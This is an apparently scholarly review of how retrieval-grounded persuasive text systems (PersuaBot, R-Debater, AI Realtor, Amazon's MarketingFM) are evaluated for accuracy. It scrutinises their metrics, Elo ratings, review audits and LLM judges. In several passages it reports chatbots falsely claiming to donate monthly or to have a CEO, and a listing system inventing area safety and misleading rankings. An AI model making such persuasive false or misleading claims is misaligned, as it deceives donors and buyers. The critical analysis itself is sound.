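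In three of the six comparisons that used GPT-3.5, the retrieval chatbot scored within 0.1 points of the plain model on persuasiveness, and its share of supported claims was 10 to 21 percentage points higher. Removing false claims may therefore reduce persuasiveness only slightly when enough true ones remain. A fair test would switch off step 4 of PersuaBot and change nothing else. A second test would keep step 4 but base the query on the false claim instead of the strategy. Without this second test, we can't tell how much of PersuaBot's advantage comes from searching by strategy.

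Preserving the strategy may not be what preserves persuasion. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed 1,017 conversations in which people asked others to donate to Save the Children. They used language models to label each message with one of 41 strategies. The broad categories of strategy in a conversation barely predicted whether it ended in a donation, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no predictive value. The typical conversation used four or five strategies, so this is a crude test, but it suggests that the particular story or donor matters more than the type of appeal.

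Two individual strategies did stand out, guilt and reciprocity. People donated in 33% of the conversations that used guilt and 56% of those that didn't, although persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already reluctant. Reciprocity had the strongest positive association with donating. Petrova and colleagues illustrate it with a persuader who promises to match the donation. A chatbot couldn't honestly make that promise, and the only factual substitute would be a real matching scheme.

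### Ratings instead of donations

None of these results shows that PersuaBot raises more money. In the donation task, each simulated donor's description fixed their decision in advance. The philanthropist, for example, would decide to donate after at least two replies, and the person who distrusted charities would refuse after at least five. The real participants were role-playing, knew that no money would change hands, and had to reply eleven times to receive a completion code.

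Letting simulated donors decide for themselves might not help much. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with the same charity and newer models in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. Depending on the model and setup, 85 to 97% of conversations ended in a donation, compared with 54% of the conversations between people that Petrova and colleagues analysed. The different persuaders may explain some of the gap, but simulated donors are probably also easier to convince. Chen and colleagues measured how often the donors gave and how much, but not whether the chatbot's claims were true.

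### A charity as the source for its own appeal

In the donation task, every fact available to PersuaBot came from Save the Children, the charity seeking donations. One simulated donor asked what was to stop the chatbot from lying. It replied that Charity Navigator, an independent evaluator, had given the charity 16 four-star ratings. The chatbot's only source for this apparently independent evidence was the charity's own website. When a real participant worried about misuse of donations, the chatbot answered that 85% of the charity's spending went to programme services.

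Both figures may well be correct. But a charity has little reason to publish a critical audit or describe a failed project on its fundraising pages, so a reply can be fully grounded and still one-sided. Adding regulators' filings and independent evaluations to the source set would help if the system also retrieved unfavourable passages. PersuaBot searches for evidence that supports a persuasive strategy, so it would tend to miss them. The tourism task has the same weakness, but it matters less for the health task because the CDC isn't selling anything.

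A supported claim can also mislead the listener. PersuaBot told a self-interested donor that giving from an individual retirement account could be tax-free and count towards the required annual withdrawal. Under U.S. law, only people aged 70½ or older can give this way, and nothing in the conversation indicated the donor's age.

Chatbots also make claims about themselves, which can't be checked against the source set. The hand-designed chatbot told donors that it gave to the charity every month. When it used GPT-3.5 with resistant donors, workers rated its honesty about being an AI at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for PersuaBot. PersuaBot avoided most such claims but still referred to "our CEO's salary", despite instructions that it was not official staff. A short list of forbidden phrases would probably catch more of these claims than retrieval would.

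### Later systems that retrieve evidence for debates

Later work on debating systems also found that retrieval can improve factual scores without weakening the rhetoric. In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a scoring method that includes "fact authenticity", the share of a debater's factual claims that a language model can verify through web search. They also scored logical validity and four rhetorical qualities, such as clarity and emotional appeal.

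Adding web search to a small Llama model raised its average score for facts and logic from 0.448 to 0.573, and its rhetorical score from 0.366 to 0.381. Search also raised both scores in all three versions of the model that had extra training. The published comparison combines facts with logic, so it doesn't show how much the facts alone improved. Of the six measures, the fact score also correlated least with human judgments, at 0.23.

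Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Debater*, took the idea of retrieval by strategy further. Their system searches 1,000 past debates for speeches on related subjects, each labelled with its forms of argument, such as an analogy or an appeal to expert opinion. It favours forms that the retrieved speakers used well, and adapts their material to the current debate. The tests used 32 other debates and the scoring method from *InspireDebate*:

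| Model | Method | Fact score | Rhetorical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No retrieval | 0.226 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o | Simple retrieval | 0.609 | 0.761 |
| GPT-4o | R-Debater | 0.627 | 0.842 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No retrieval | 0.158 | 0.783 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Simple retrieval | 0.582 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | R-Debater | 0.594 | 0.866 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No retrieval | 0.190 | 0.780 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Simple retrieval | 0.567 | 0.772 |
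| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | R-Debater | 0.701 | 0.789 |

Simple retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in the fact scores. R-Debater's extra steps improved the rhetoric more, at least with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Experienced debaters preferred R-Debater's speeches 76% of the time and never chose those from simple retrieval. However, the percentages exactly match 29, 6, 3 and 0 votes out of 38, so there may have been only 38 votes. In that case, the version without retrieval beat simple retrieval by only three votes.

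Li and colleagues describe the fact score as covering the correctness, credibility and relevance of cited information, which is broader than the share of claims that are true. They didn't measure fabrication separately. The scores also look odd as a measure of truth. GPT-4o scored 0.226 here without retrieval, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.831 for fact authenticity in *InspireDebate*. The debates were different, but GPT-4o surely didn't get more than three quarters of its facts wrong. A low score could mean that a speech cited little evidence, that the judge couldn't find the evidence, or that the model made it up.

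Another problem is that R-Debater retrieves from what earlier debaters said rather than from verified facts. It checks its drafts before accepting them, but only for whether they keep to the assigned side, answer the opponent and use the intended form of argument. If a debater once made up a statistic, R-Debater could retrieve and repeat it.

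## AI Realtor: property listings built from listing data

A home for sale comes with a record of its price, size and rooms, so a model writing the listing has less need than PersuaBot to search for facts. In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put this record directly into the prompt and used retrieval to find how the home differed from others on the market. They first released the work in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. House hunters clearly preferred the system's listings to those written by human estate agents, but there is much less evidence on the listings' accuracy.

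### How the system chooses what to praise

The records came from the property site Zillow and had 95 fields, including price, living area, year of construction and an average school rating. AI Realtor turns a record into a listing in four steps:

1. A classifier predicts which selling points the record justifies, such as good storage or convenient transport.
2. The system adjusts this selection for a particular buyer, who has rated how much each selling point matters.
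3. It retrieves the ten listings with the most similar features and looks for selling points that make the home stand out. It also ranks the home against others in its zip code, neighbourhood and city.
4. A language model, GPT-4o in the best version, receives the record, the selling points and the comparisons, and writes one persuasive paragraph.

The third step draws on marketing research suggesting that pleasant surprises leave a deeper impression. The published prompts for the fourth step, unlike PersuaBot's instructions, contain no rule against adding facts.

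To train the classifier, the researchers had a language model collect attractive phrases from agents' listings and sort them into categories of selling points, such as flooring, parking and views. The model then labelled which selling points each listing mentioned, and a neural network learned to predict those labels from the home's record. For a home with record x, the network gives each selling point j a score sⱼ(x) between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the selling points that score at least 0.5.

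The network's predictions were right 69.4% of the time, compared with about 59% for a language model asked directly and 54.2% for always choosing the more common answer for each selling point. The network was more accurate on concrete matters such as layout (about 78%) than on subjective ones such as ambience (about 61%).

These figures measure how well the network predicts what agents write, not whether it is true of the home. If the network predicts good storage and the agent didn't mention storage, the prediction counts as an error even if the flat has good storage. If agents habitually call dark flats sunny, predicting "sunny" for a dark flat counts as correct. The remaining 30.6% is therefore not a fabrication rate, and the 69.4% doesn't show that the selling points are true.

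Yang (2026), one of the system's designers, points out in the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the predictions mainly decide what to emphasise, while facts such as the price come directly from the record. This is reassuring when the record supports the selling point, for example by listing hardwood floors. But if the classifier wrongly selects views and the record mentions none, GPT-4o is told to praise a view it has no information about. This resembles the forms with a required field, which models filled in whether or not they had the information.

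The buyer's preferences make this more likely. The system keeps a selling point for a particular buyer if

sⱼ(x) + c(rⱼ − r₀) ≥ 0.5,

where rⱼ is the buyer's rating of its importance, r₀ is a baseline rating, and c controls how much preferences count. Suppose c is 0.1 and the baseline is 3 out of 5. A home that scores 0.4 for outdoor space would normally miss the threshold. For a buyer who rates outdoor space 5, the total is 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, and the system now recommends mentioning it. The home is the same, but the buyer's wish has made up for weak evidence.

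A listing for a condominium in Chicago's Bronzeville neighbourhood suggests how far this can go. AI Realtor described the home as "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety" and the community as "known for its top-tier safety". Plain GPT-4o mentioned the same home's security system but made no claim about the safety of the area. The main record fields and selling-point categories include school ratings and security systems but nothing on crime, so the claim probably came from what the buyer wanted. (U.S. housing law also restricts advertisements that state a preference for buyers of a particular sex or family status, so the reference to a single mother could be a problem even if everything else were true.)

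### What the trial compared

About 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market took part in the trial, for which the researchers selected about 1,000 listings. Participants first said what they were looking for. In each of ten comparisons, they then read two descriptions of the same home and chose the one that made them more interested. They saw the home's photographs and basic details, but not who or what had written each description.

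The researchers used these choices to rate the writers with the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Every writer started with a rating of 1000.

| Writer | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI Realtor | 1315 | 1034 |
| Without the retrieved comparisons | 1230 | 1087 |
| With predicted selling points only | 1151 | 1037 |
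| Plain model with the full record | 1052 | 1024 |
| Model trained on agents' listings | – | 749 |

Human agents scored 947, and a model told to write dull descriptions scored 301. The study's text reports the full system's score as 1318 instead of 1315, a difference too small to matter.

The study has no ungrounded arm, because even plain GPT-4o received every attribute in the record. The trial compared ways of selecting and presenting those facts. An ungrounded arm might have given GPT-4o only the address and the number of bedrooms.

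Even retrieval's effect on persuasiveness is uncertain. With GPT-4o, the retrieved comparisons raised the rating by 85 points, which implies a win rate of about 62% against the version without them. With GPT-4o-mini, they lowered it by 53 points and left the full system barely ahead of the plain model. The smaller model may have been worse at turning rankings into sensible sentences, or the difference may be noise. The revised version of the study reports that not every added module brought a statistically significant gain, and that ratings computed from 75% of the votes were within about 30 points of the final ones.

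AI Realtor tailored its listings to each participant's preferences, while the human agents wrote one listing for everybody, which complicates the comparison. But the version that had only predicted selling points didn't use those preferences, and its rating still implies that it would beat the agents about 76% of the time.

### Why 89% became 70%

An Elo rating can be converted into an expected win rate. If two writers have ratings A and B, the first should win a share of

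1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a rating of 1318 against 947 gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−371/400)), or 89%. Yet Wu and colleagues report a "70% winning edge" over human agents on the project's web page. A 70% win rate would correspond to a gap of only about 147 points.

The 70% and 89% figures come from different calculations. The 70% probably comes from the study's win-rate chart, which shows strong and slight wins in direct contests between AI Realtor, human agents and the plain model. The 89% is a prediction from ratings that also depend on how each writer did against all the others. Eleven writers make 55 possible pairs, so about 1,000 comparisons spread evenly would give only about 18 direct contests per pair. The margin of error on a 70% win rate would then be about 21 percentage points.

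The chart may also combine the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini versions of AI Realtor. The ratings imply that the GPT-4o-mini version would beat human agents only 62% of the time, and the average of 62% and 89% is 76%. "Edge" may instead mean wins minus losses, in which case AI Realtor won 85% of the contests and lost 15%.

A firmer estimate comes from a later test of whether AI Realtor was winning only because its prose was smoother. GPT-4o first polished the agents' listings for clarity and style. In 336 comparisons, AI Realtor then won 254, lost 51 and tied 31. Yang reports an 83.3% win rate, which excludes the ties. The Elo ratings from the same test, 1168 and 832, imply 87%, slightly above the direct result. The polished listings still weren't personalised, so the 83% measures the advantage of the whole system, including its information about the buyer.

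A language model couldn't replace the participants. Given their earlier choices and comments as examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted 61.6% of their choices in the main trial. One cause of its mistakes was a bias towards longer descriptions.

### Two faithfulness scores

To check accuracy, Wu and colleagues defined one score for attributes that a listing has to state exactly and another for those it can state roughly. The exact attributes are price, living area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms. The approximate ones are the address and a field called home insights, which contains short highlights such as "Large island" or "Lake views". For a listing L,

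Faithful_hard(L) = Σ eval_hard(L, x) / |supp(L, X_hard)|,

Faithful_soft(L) = Σ (eval_soft(L, x) / 10) / |supp(L, X_soft)|.

X_hard and X_soft are the two sets of attributes, and each sum covers only supp(L, X), the attributes in X that the listing mentions. The function eval_hard is 1 if the listing states the attribute correctly and 0 otherwise, while eval_soft is a score from 0 to 10. GPT-4o extracted the details from each listing. The extracted numbers had to match the record, and GPT-4o scored the approximate attributes.

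AI Realtor's listing for a flat in Printers Row, a Chicago neighbourhood, gives a price of $297,500, an area of 876 square feet, one bedroom and one bathroom. If all four match the record, the exact score is 4/4, or 100%. If the listing had said "nearly 900 square feet", the score would have been 3/4, or 75%. The listing also gives the full address, which should earn 10 out of 10. Suppose GPT-4o rates the home insights 8 out of 10. The approximate score is then (1.0 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. As with FActScore, leaving out an attribute doesn't lower a listing's score.

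The published chart compares human agents, the model trained on their listings, the plain model and AI Realtor. AI Realtor scored higher on the exact attributes than both the human agents and the model trained on their listings. The chart doesn't list the values, but the scale in the 2025 version runs from 80% to 100%, so the differences are presumably modest.

The human agents lost points partly because they rounded. One wrote that a home with four bedrooms and 3.5 bathrooms offered "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft". Taken alone, this phrase scores 3/3 if GPT-4o extracts 1,828 and 2/3 if it extracts 2,000. The rounded figure is 9% too high and would be an overclaim if the exact one weren't next to it. Wu and colleagues doubt that such wording should count as hallucination, though some participants complained about it. The agents' lower score is therefore weak evidence that they invent more than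 the models do.

The model trained on agents' listings also had the record's features in its prompt, but it was less faithful to them than the other models. Wu and colleagues think that models tend to copy numbers from the prompt and that training on listings weakened this tendency. The model may instead have learned to round numbers as agents do. In either case, the training text affected how the model used the facts in its prompt.

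### Where GPT-4o and people disagreed

Three graduate students repeated GPT-4o's accuracy checks by hand. They ranked the writers in much the same order as GPT-4o on the exact attributes, but in a different order on the approximate ones. In both sets of results, AI Realtor did better than the human agents on the exact attributes and about as well on the approximate ones.

The students also agreed less with one another about the approximate attributes. Their kappa was 0.74 for the exact attributes and 0.58 for the approximate ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

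GPT-4o's instructions may explain some of the divergence. An address counted as a good match if the listing got even part of it right, such as the city and state, so any Chicago listing that mentioned Chicago could do well. For home insights, a good match required only "a significant subset" of the true highlights, and there was no specific penalty for invented ones, so a listing could add an invented lake view to five genuine highlights and still get full marks.

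Because of this disagreement, the ranking on exact attributes is more trustworthy than the one on approximate attributes. But the students judged the same few attributes as GPT-4o, so their agreement with GPT-4o shows that it read the numbers properly, not that the rest of the listing was true.

### Inventions outside the record

The check adapts FActScore but reverses its direction. It starts from selected attributes in the record and looks for each one in the text, so it doesn't score claims that correspond to none of those attributes.

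The Printers Row listing makes about two dozen checkable claims, and the exact score covers four of them. The others include claims that the building dates from 1998, that the garage is secure and that ample storage is rare in similarly priced listings. Some of these overlap with the home insights, but most are not checked individually. GPT-4o could add the nonexistent Farley High School to the listing without changing the exact score.

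One of the study's examples contains an apparent error of this kind. A plain model advertised a 956-square-foot house in Fuller Park as having a "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". The model trained on agents' listings described the same house as close to a park with an Olympic-sized pool. The plain model had probably presented the park's public pool as part of the house. The description could still get an exact score of 100% if the house's price, area and room counts were correct. Mentioning a pool might even raise the approximate score, if the record listed the one in the park.

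The participant who compared these two descriptions preferred the one with the bonus pool, explaining that "more description is better" for a property of real interest. This is only one choice, but it shows that a description with a false or misleading detail can receive a higher persuasiveness rating.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their system keeps "the same level of factual accuracy" as human experts. The evidence supports this only for four numbers per listing and, less firmly, for addresses and highlights. The faithfulness chart also leaves out the version of AI Realtor without retrieved comparisons, so there is no way to tell whether retrieval made the listings more or less accurate.

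A better check would extract every claim from the listing and compare it with the whole record. But it might also flag true details that an agent saw on a visit, such as the 23-foot-wide living room in one human-written listing, so someone who knows the home would have to review the flags.

The record itself may draw on the agents' prose. For a condominium in the West Town neighbourhood, the human agent wrote of a "light-filled sanctuary" and a "personal rooftop oasis", and AI Realtor used both phrases in its description. They probably came from the home insights field, since it contains promotional wording such as "Tons of cabinet space". If an agent's exaggeration entered the record, AI Realtor could repeat it and the check would count it as faithful.

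### "Top 2% for amenities"

The same West Town description placed the condominium "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago". The participant who read it commented, "What does that even mean. That is nonsense", and preferred the human agent's version.

The participant had a point. AI Realtor ranks homes by the classifier's scores, which predict what a human agent would mention. "Top 2% for amenities" therefore seems to mean that the home scored higher than 98% of Chicago listings on how likely an agent would be to mention its amenities. Most buyers would instead take it to mean that the home has more or better amenities than 98% of others.

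GPT-4o may also have attached the ranking to the wrong features. It illustrated the claim with in-unit laundry, an intercom, garage parking and a storage room. The system classes features such as rooftop terraces, pools and gyms as amenities, but puts laundry, parking and storage in other categories. The high score may have come from the rooftop terrace, which GPT-4o had praised in the previous sentence.

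This claim is grounded in a narrow sense, because the ranking was presumably in the prompt. The faithfulness scores don't reflect it, since a ranking isn't one of the attributes they cover. A checker with access to the whole prompt would probably approve the claim if GPT-4o had copied the percentage correctly. Someone would find the fault only by asking how the system calculated the ranking and whether a buyer would understand it that way.

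Another AI Realtor listing ranked a house's flooring "among the top 2% in the area", but the participant who compared it with the plain model's version didn't mind and chose it, calling it more descriptive "without going overboard". A precise percentage can make a weak claim sound well researched, so this kind of retrieved comparison is riskier than ordinary puffery.

A simpler weakness of comparing a home with the ten retrieved listings is that ten is a small sample. If a fifth of comparable homes had built-in storage, ten chosen at random would all lack it about 11% of the time, and the feature would look rare. Some of the ten might also have storage that is missing from their records. A safer statement would be "only one of the ten most similar homes we found lists garage parking", which a buyer can understand and an editor can check.

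## Amazon's search advertisements: 150,000 texts reviewed by people

AI Realtor starts from the record of one home, but the keyword that triggers a search advertisement may match thousands of products. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* describes MarketingFM, which researchers at Amazon built to find suitable products and write these advertisements for an online shop, presumably Amazon's own. People accepted or rejected 150,000 of its texts, more than eight times as many as RAGTruth contains.

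### From a keyword to fifteen short texts

For a keyword such as "wireless headphones for gym", MarketingFM retrieves the titles and descriptions of several products. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, then writes twelve ad headlines and three ad descriptions.

Headlines had to be under 30 characters, and more than half of the keywords took up 15 of those. Haiku repeatedly exceeded the limit, so the researchers had it write twice as many texts as they needed and then shorten them in a second call.

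The published prompt for this second call contains the draft and the keyword but not the product records, so a model that shortens "may reduce eye strain" to "reduces eye strain" can't check the change against them. The prompt for headlines that urge the shopper to act, such as "Shop at" followed by the shop's name, also has no place for product records. If the system follows these prompts exactly, it writes some headlines without retrieval. Those headlines could have served as a small comparison group, but the researchers don't report a separate rejection rate for them.

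They don't report one for any other version without retrieval either. The study can compare two ways of retrieving products, but it can't show how much retrieval itself helped.

### The Stanley Cup problem

The first retriever used embedding search, in which a small general-purpose model compared the keyword with every product record. It failed on "Stanley Cup", which is a hockey trophy but also what many shoppers type when they want a Stanley drinking cup. The retriever failed to distinguish between the two, so the advertisements were misleading.

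Like the Gouda figure, those advertisements would probably have passed a faithfulness check against the retrieved records. Models also don't reliably detect when their material is unsuitable. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the retrieved text didn't contain enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. MarketingFM has even less opportunity to decline, because it has to produce fifteen texts for every keyword.

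The second retriever looks up the keyword on the shop's own search results page and takes the first few products, without comparing meanings. This works better partly because shop search engines can learn from customers. Amazon Science's *From structured search to learning-to-rank-and-retrieve* describes a retrieval method that uses customer feedback. If people who type "stanley cup" keep buying drinking cups, cups should rise to the top of the page.

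Shoppers who click the advertisement also land on the results page, so they see the source set themselves. The advertisement matches the page only until the page changes, so the researchers regularly refresh the stored products. Baidu sought the same match by training its model.

Embedding search can work for shopping. *KuaiSearch* (2026) tested search methods on shop data and found that embedding methods beat word matching on most measures. The best was a model with extra training on such data. Amazon's first retriever probably failed because its general-purpose model reflected how people write about the Stanley Cup but not what shoppers mean by it.

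*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that paraphrases of the same prompt led a word-based retriever to return different documents, which made the model's answers less consistent. An advertiser could test for this by entering several versions of a keyword and comparing the products retrieved.

### From 15% to 2.79%

The first test, on about 3,000 keywords, used embedding search to find products, and reviewers rejected 15% of the texts, including 10% for irrelevance. The second test, on 10,000 keywords, used products from the results page, and reviewers rejected 2.79%, including 1.36% for irrelevance. The researchers credit the new retriever for the drop.

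It probably helped, but the two rates seem to measure different things. The first test's breakdown is by keyword, with 65% accepted, 19% "accept but mixed" and 15% rejected. The second test counts individual headlines and descriptions. Its 4,185 rejected texts could come from 279 keywords with fifteen rejected texts each, or from 4,185 keywords with one each. If the errors were independent, about 35% of keywords would have at least one rejected text, close to the 34% that were mixed or rejected in the first test.

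Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong product can cause errors in all fifteen texts, so the true share of affected keywords in the second test is probably well below 35%. The published figures don't show whether the improvement was fivefold, as a direct comparison of 15% and 2.79% would imply, or much smaller.

The researchers also changed other parts of the system between the tests. They revised the prompts to include more calls to action and to use the keyword more often. They also had a language model score each headline's relevance from 0 to 5 and replace any that scored below 4. About a quarter of the unfiltered texts scored below 4. If the reviewers saw the texts after filtering, the filter would have lowered the rejection rate even with the old retriever. A fair comparison would run both retrievers on the same keywords with the same prompts and filter.

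### About 580 overclaims

Each rejection in the second test came with a reason:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of all texts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to the keyword | 48.64% | 1.36% | 2,040 |
| Too specific | 22.49% | 0.63% | 940 |
| Overclaim | 13.92% | 0.39% | 580 |
| Mentions a sale or discount | 7.11% | 0.20% | 300 |
| Narrows the audience | 5.96% | 0.17% | 250 |
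| Too creative, or other | 1.88% | 0.05% | 80 |

The researchers define an overclaim as text that exaggerates a product's features or benefits "beyond what is reasonable or substantiated". This is their closest measure of unsupported claims. Overclaims made up 0.39% of texts (13.92% of 2.79%).

Each of these 580 texts is a single headline or description, and a shopper usually sees several texts together. The partner search engine isn't named, but Google's *About responsive search ads* describes a format that fits, with up to three headlines and two descriptions per advertisement. If overclaims were spread at random, about 1.9% of advertisements with five texts would contain at least one.

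The reviewers had no category for false claims. They might have put a wrong feature under "not relevant", which was defined to include promoting "a different product or feature". If every irrelevant text also contained an unsupported claim, the rate would be 1.75% instead of 0.39%. The true rate by the reviewers' verdicts is probably much nearer 0.39%, because an irrelevant text can be accurate about the wrong product.

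### Text too general to be wrong

Even 1.75% is low compared with the rate for restaurant descriptions in RAGTruth, but the texts are hardly comparable. A headline with one claim has far fewer chances to be wrong than a description with twelve, and some headlines make no claim at all. "Find the Right Desk Lamp", which uses 24 of the 30 characters allowed, asserts nothing a customer could dispute.

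The review rules have a similar effect. An advertisement for "desk lamp" has to suit a whole page of lamps, so a reviewer could reject "Three Brightness Levels" as too specific even if the first lamp on the page has them. The rules also forbid mentioning sales or discounts, which quickly go out of date.

Descriptions can be up to 90 characters long in Google's format, which leaves more room for overclaims. One example in the reviewers' interface, "Athletic Greens packs essential vitamins and minerals for energy and health", makes a claim about ingredients and implies one about health. Descriptions make up a fifth of the texts and probably a larger share of the overclaims, but the published results don't report them separately.

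Length may also affect accuracy per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that factual precision in generated biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. This is only loosely relevant to headlines, which are far shorter, and the number of claims surely matters more.

Vagueness can also be a deliberate remedy. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, discuss Google's 2023 demonstration of Bard, in which the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the sentence would have been true. Their method works as follows:

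1. The model splits its text into claims and gives a confidence score to each.
2. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of increasingly general versions.
3. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
4. The model joins the results into a new text.

A doubtful "five-year guarantee" might become "comes with a guarantee". Goren and colleagues measure what this costs as

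coverage = I(new text) / I(original text),

where I adds up the information in a text's claims, and a claim contains more information if it rules out more possibilities. In tests with five models, generalising claims gave a better trade-off between errors and lost information than deleting them. This might suit product descriptions better than the deletions that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested, although the confidence scores come from the model itself and not from a product record.

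A text can score higher by being vague, just as it can by saying less, so *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) recommends reporting how much specificity a text retains alongside its accuracy. Amazon's researchers don't report how many checkable claims their texts contain. If one text in five made a single claim and the rest made none, a text-level overclaim rate of 0.39% would mean that about 2% of claims were overclaims.

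### What the reviewers missed

The researchers audited a sample of the human verdicts and found that 3% of acceptances and 29% of rejections were wrong. The combined error rate was 3.71%, which they describe as "confirming the trustworthiness of human evaluations".

That error rate is higher than the rejection rate of 2.79%. The audit makes it possible to estimate how many texts were really bad. (The correction formula for checkers isn't needed, because the audit gives the share of each verdict that was wrong.) Bad texts include the acceptances that should have been rejections and the rejections that were right:

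0.9721 × 0.03 + 0.0279 × 0.71 = 0.049.

About 4.9% of the texts, or 7,300, were therefore bad. By this estimate, the reviewers caught only 40% of the bad texts, rejecting about 3,000 and accepting about 4,400. They also rejected some 1,200 texts that were fine.

The result depends heavily on the 3% error rate among acceptances, because almost all the texts were accepted. If 1% of acceptances had been wrong, the share of bad texts would be 3.0%, and if 5% had been wrong, it would be 6.8%. The researchers don't give the size of the audit sample, so the margin of error is hard to judge.

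The audit also doesn't break down the mistakes by reason. If overclaims were as common among all bad texts as among the rejected ones, their rate would rise from 0.39% to about 0.7%. If nearly all the wrongly accepted texts were overclaims, the rate would exceed 3%. Overclaims may well be easy to miss, since a reviewer has to open the product page to notice one, while a hockey advertisement for a drinking cup is obviously wrong.

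People reviewing advertisements also seem to miss faults when nothing draws attention to them. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied AI-generated video advertisements. When reviewers saw the findings of automated judges, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same advertisements without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these two had reviewed the advertisements both with and without the findings. Without them, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first twenty advertisements and 12% in the last twenty, while the typical time per advertisement fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes.

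Reviewers may have made some of the extra marks because they deferred to the judges, and the faults were in pictures rather than text. Still, a reviewer who expects to accept 97 of every 100 headlines has good reason to skim them.

### An agreement rate below that of no judge at all

Human review is expensive, so the researchers built AutoEval-Main to replace most of it. It first applies simple rules, such as a list of forbidden words. A language model then gives each text two scores from 0 to 5, one for relevance to the keyword and the products and one for generality, meaning the text is neither too narrow nor too vague. A text must reach a threshold on both scores.

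AutoEval-Main agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of the texts, which the researchers call "substantial alignment", but a judge that accepted every text would have agreed on 97.21%.

The disagreements show what the judge actually does:

| | Reviewers accepted | Reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 88.31% | 1.53% |
| **Judge rejected** | 8.90% | 1.26% |

The reviewers rejected 2.79% of the texts. The judge passed 55% of those, which is 1.53% of all the texts. It also rejected more than 15,000 texts, and the reviewers had accepted seven out of eight of these.

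This is a general problem with agreement rates when errors are rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example from Meta in which 8.3% of the responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and another caught 57%. The second had the higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. They recommend balanced accuracy, or the equivalent Youden's J,

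J = detection rate − false-alarm rate,

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses or accepts everything. Kappa, which the AI Realtor study used, can also mislead when one kind of verdict is rare.

Checker errors shrink the measured difference between two systems to a fraction J of the real difference, where J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. AutoEval-Main has a detection rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, so its J is 0.36, and a real improvement would appear little more than a third as large as it is.

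All these figures treat the human verdicts as correct, and the audit suggests that many weren't. The judge might have been right to reject some of the texts that people accepted. It could have caught between 9% and 85% of the texts that were actually bad, depending on how its mistakes overlap with the reviewers' mistakes. The auditors would have to recheck texts on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed to narrow that range.

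AutoEval-Main may still be worth using to decide which texts people review first. A text it rejected was more than four times as likely as the average text to be rejected by people, and it costs about one two-hundredth as much as human review. It isn't a good replacement for the reviewers, because it would pass more than half of the texts they rejected.

### Giving the judge the product records

The researchers tried several versions of the judge. The detection and false-alarm rates below follow from their published disagreement rates. The two thresholds are the minimum scores for relevance and generality.

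| Version of the judge | Agreement | Rejections caught | Good texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Relevance, keyword only | 63.1% | 45% | 36% | 54% |
| Relevance, with product records | 79.8% | 44% | 19% | 63% |
| With records, thresholds 2 and 3 | 89.6% | 45% | 9% | 68% |
| With records, thresholds 3 and 3 | 83.3% | 49% | 16% | 67% |
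| With records, thresholds 4 and 3 | 63.8% | 65% | 36% | 64% |

Giving the judge product records nearly halved the share of good texts it rejected but didn't help it catch more bad ones. The drop in wrong rejections makes sense for relevance. Without the records, a judge that sees the keyword "Stanley Cup" might reject a good advertisement for a drinking cup because it doesn't know that the shop sells cups.

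The version with thresholds of 2 and 3 looks best in the table, but the generality score may explain less of the improvement than it appears to. Adding a second requirement can't make a judge reject fewer texts, so this version must have rejected fewer because its relevance threshold was lower than that of the version above it, or because the prompt had changed.

Agarwaal and colleagues saw a similar benefit from a fuller set of sources. At first, their script judge flagged numbers as unsupported when they appeared on the product's packaging but not in its written listing. Human raters found 94% of the judge's verdicts correct when it also received the text in the listing's photographs, compared with 50% without that text.

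### No score for the truth of a claim

AutoEval-Main gives two scores, one for relevance and one for generality. Neither measures whether the product records support a claim, although the researchers write that AutoEval-Main checks factual accuracy and prevents hallucinations and overclaims. The judge's prompt includes a list of faults to avoid, which may mention overclaims. But "Desk Lamps That Prevent Eye Strain" could still score well on both measures, because it is relevant to its keyword and general enough for a page of lamps.

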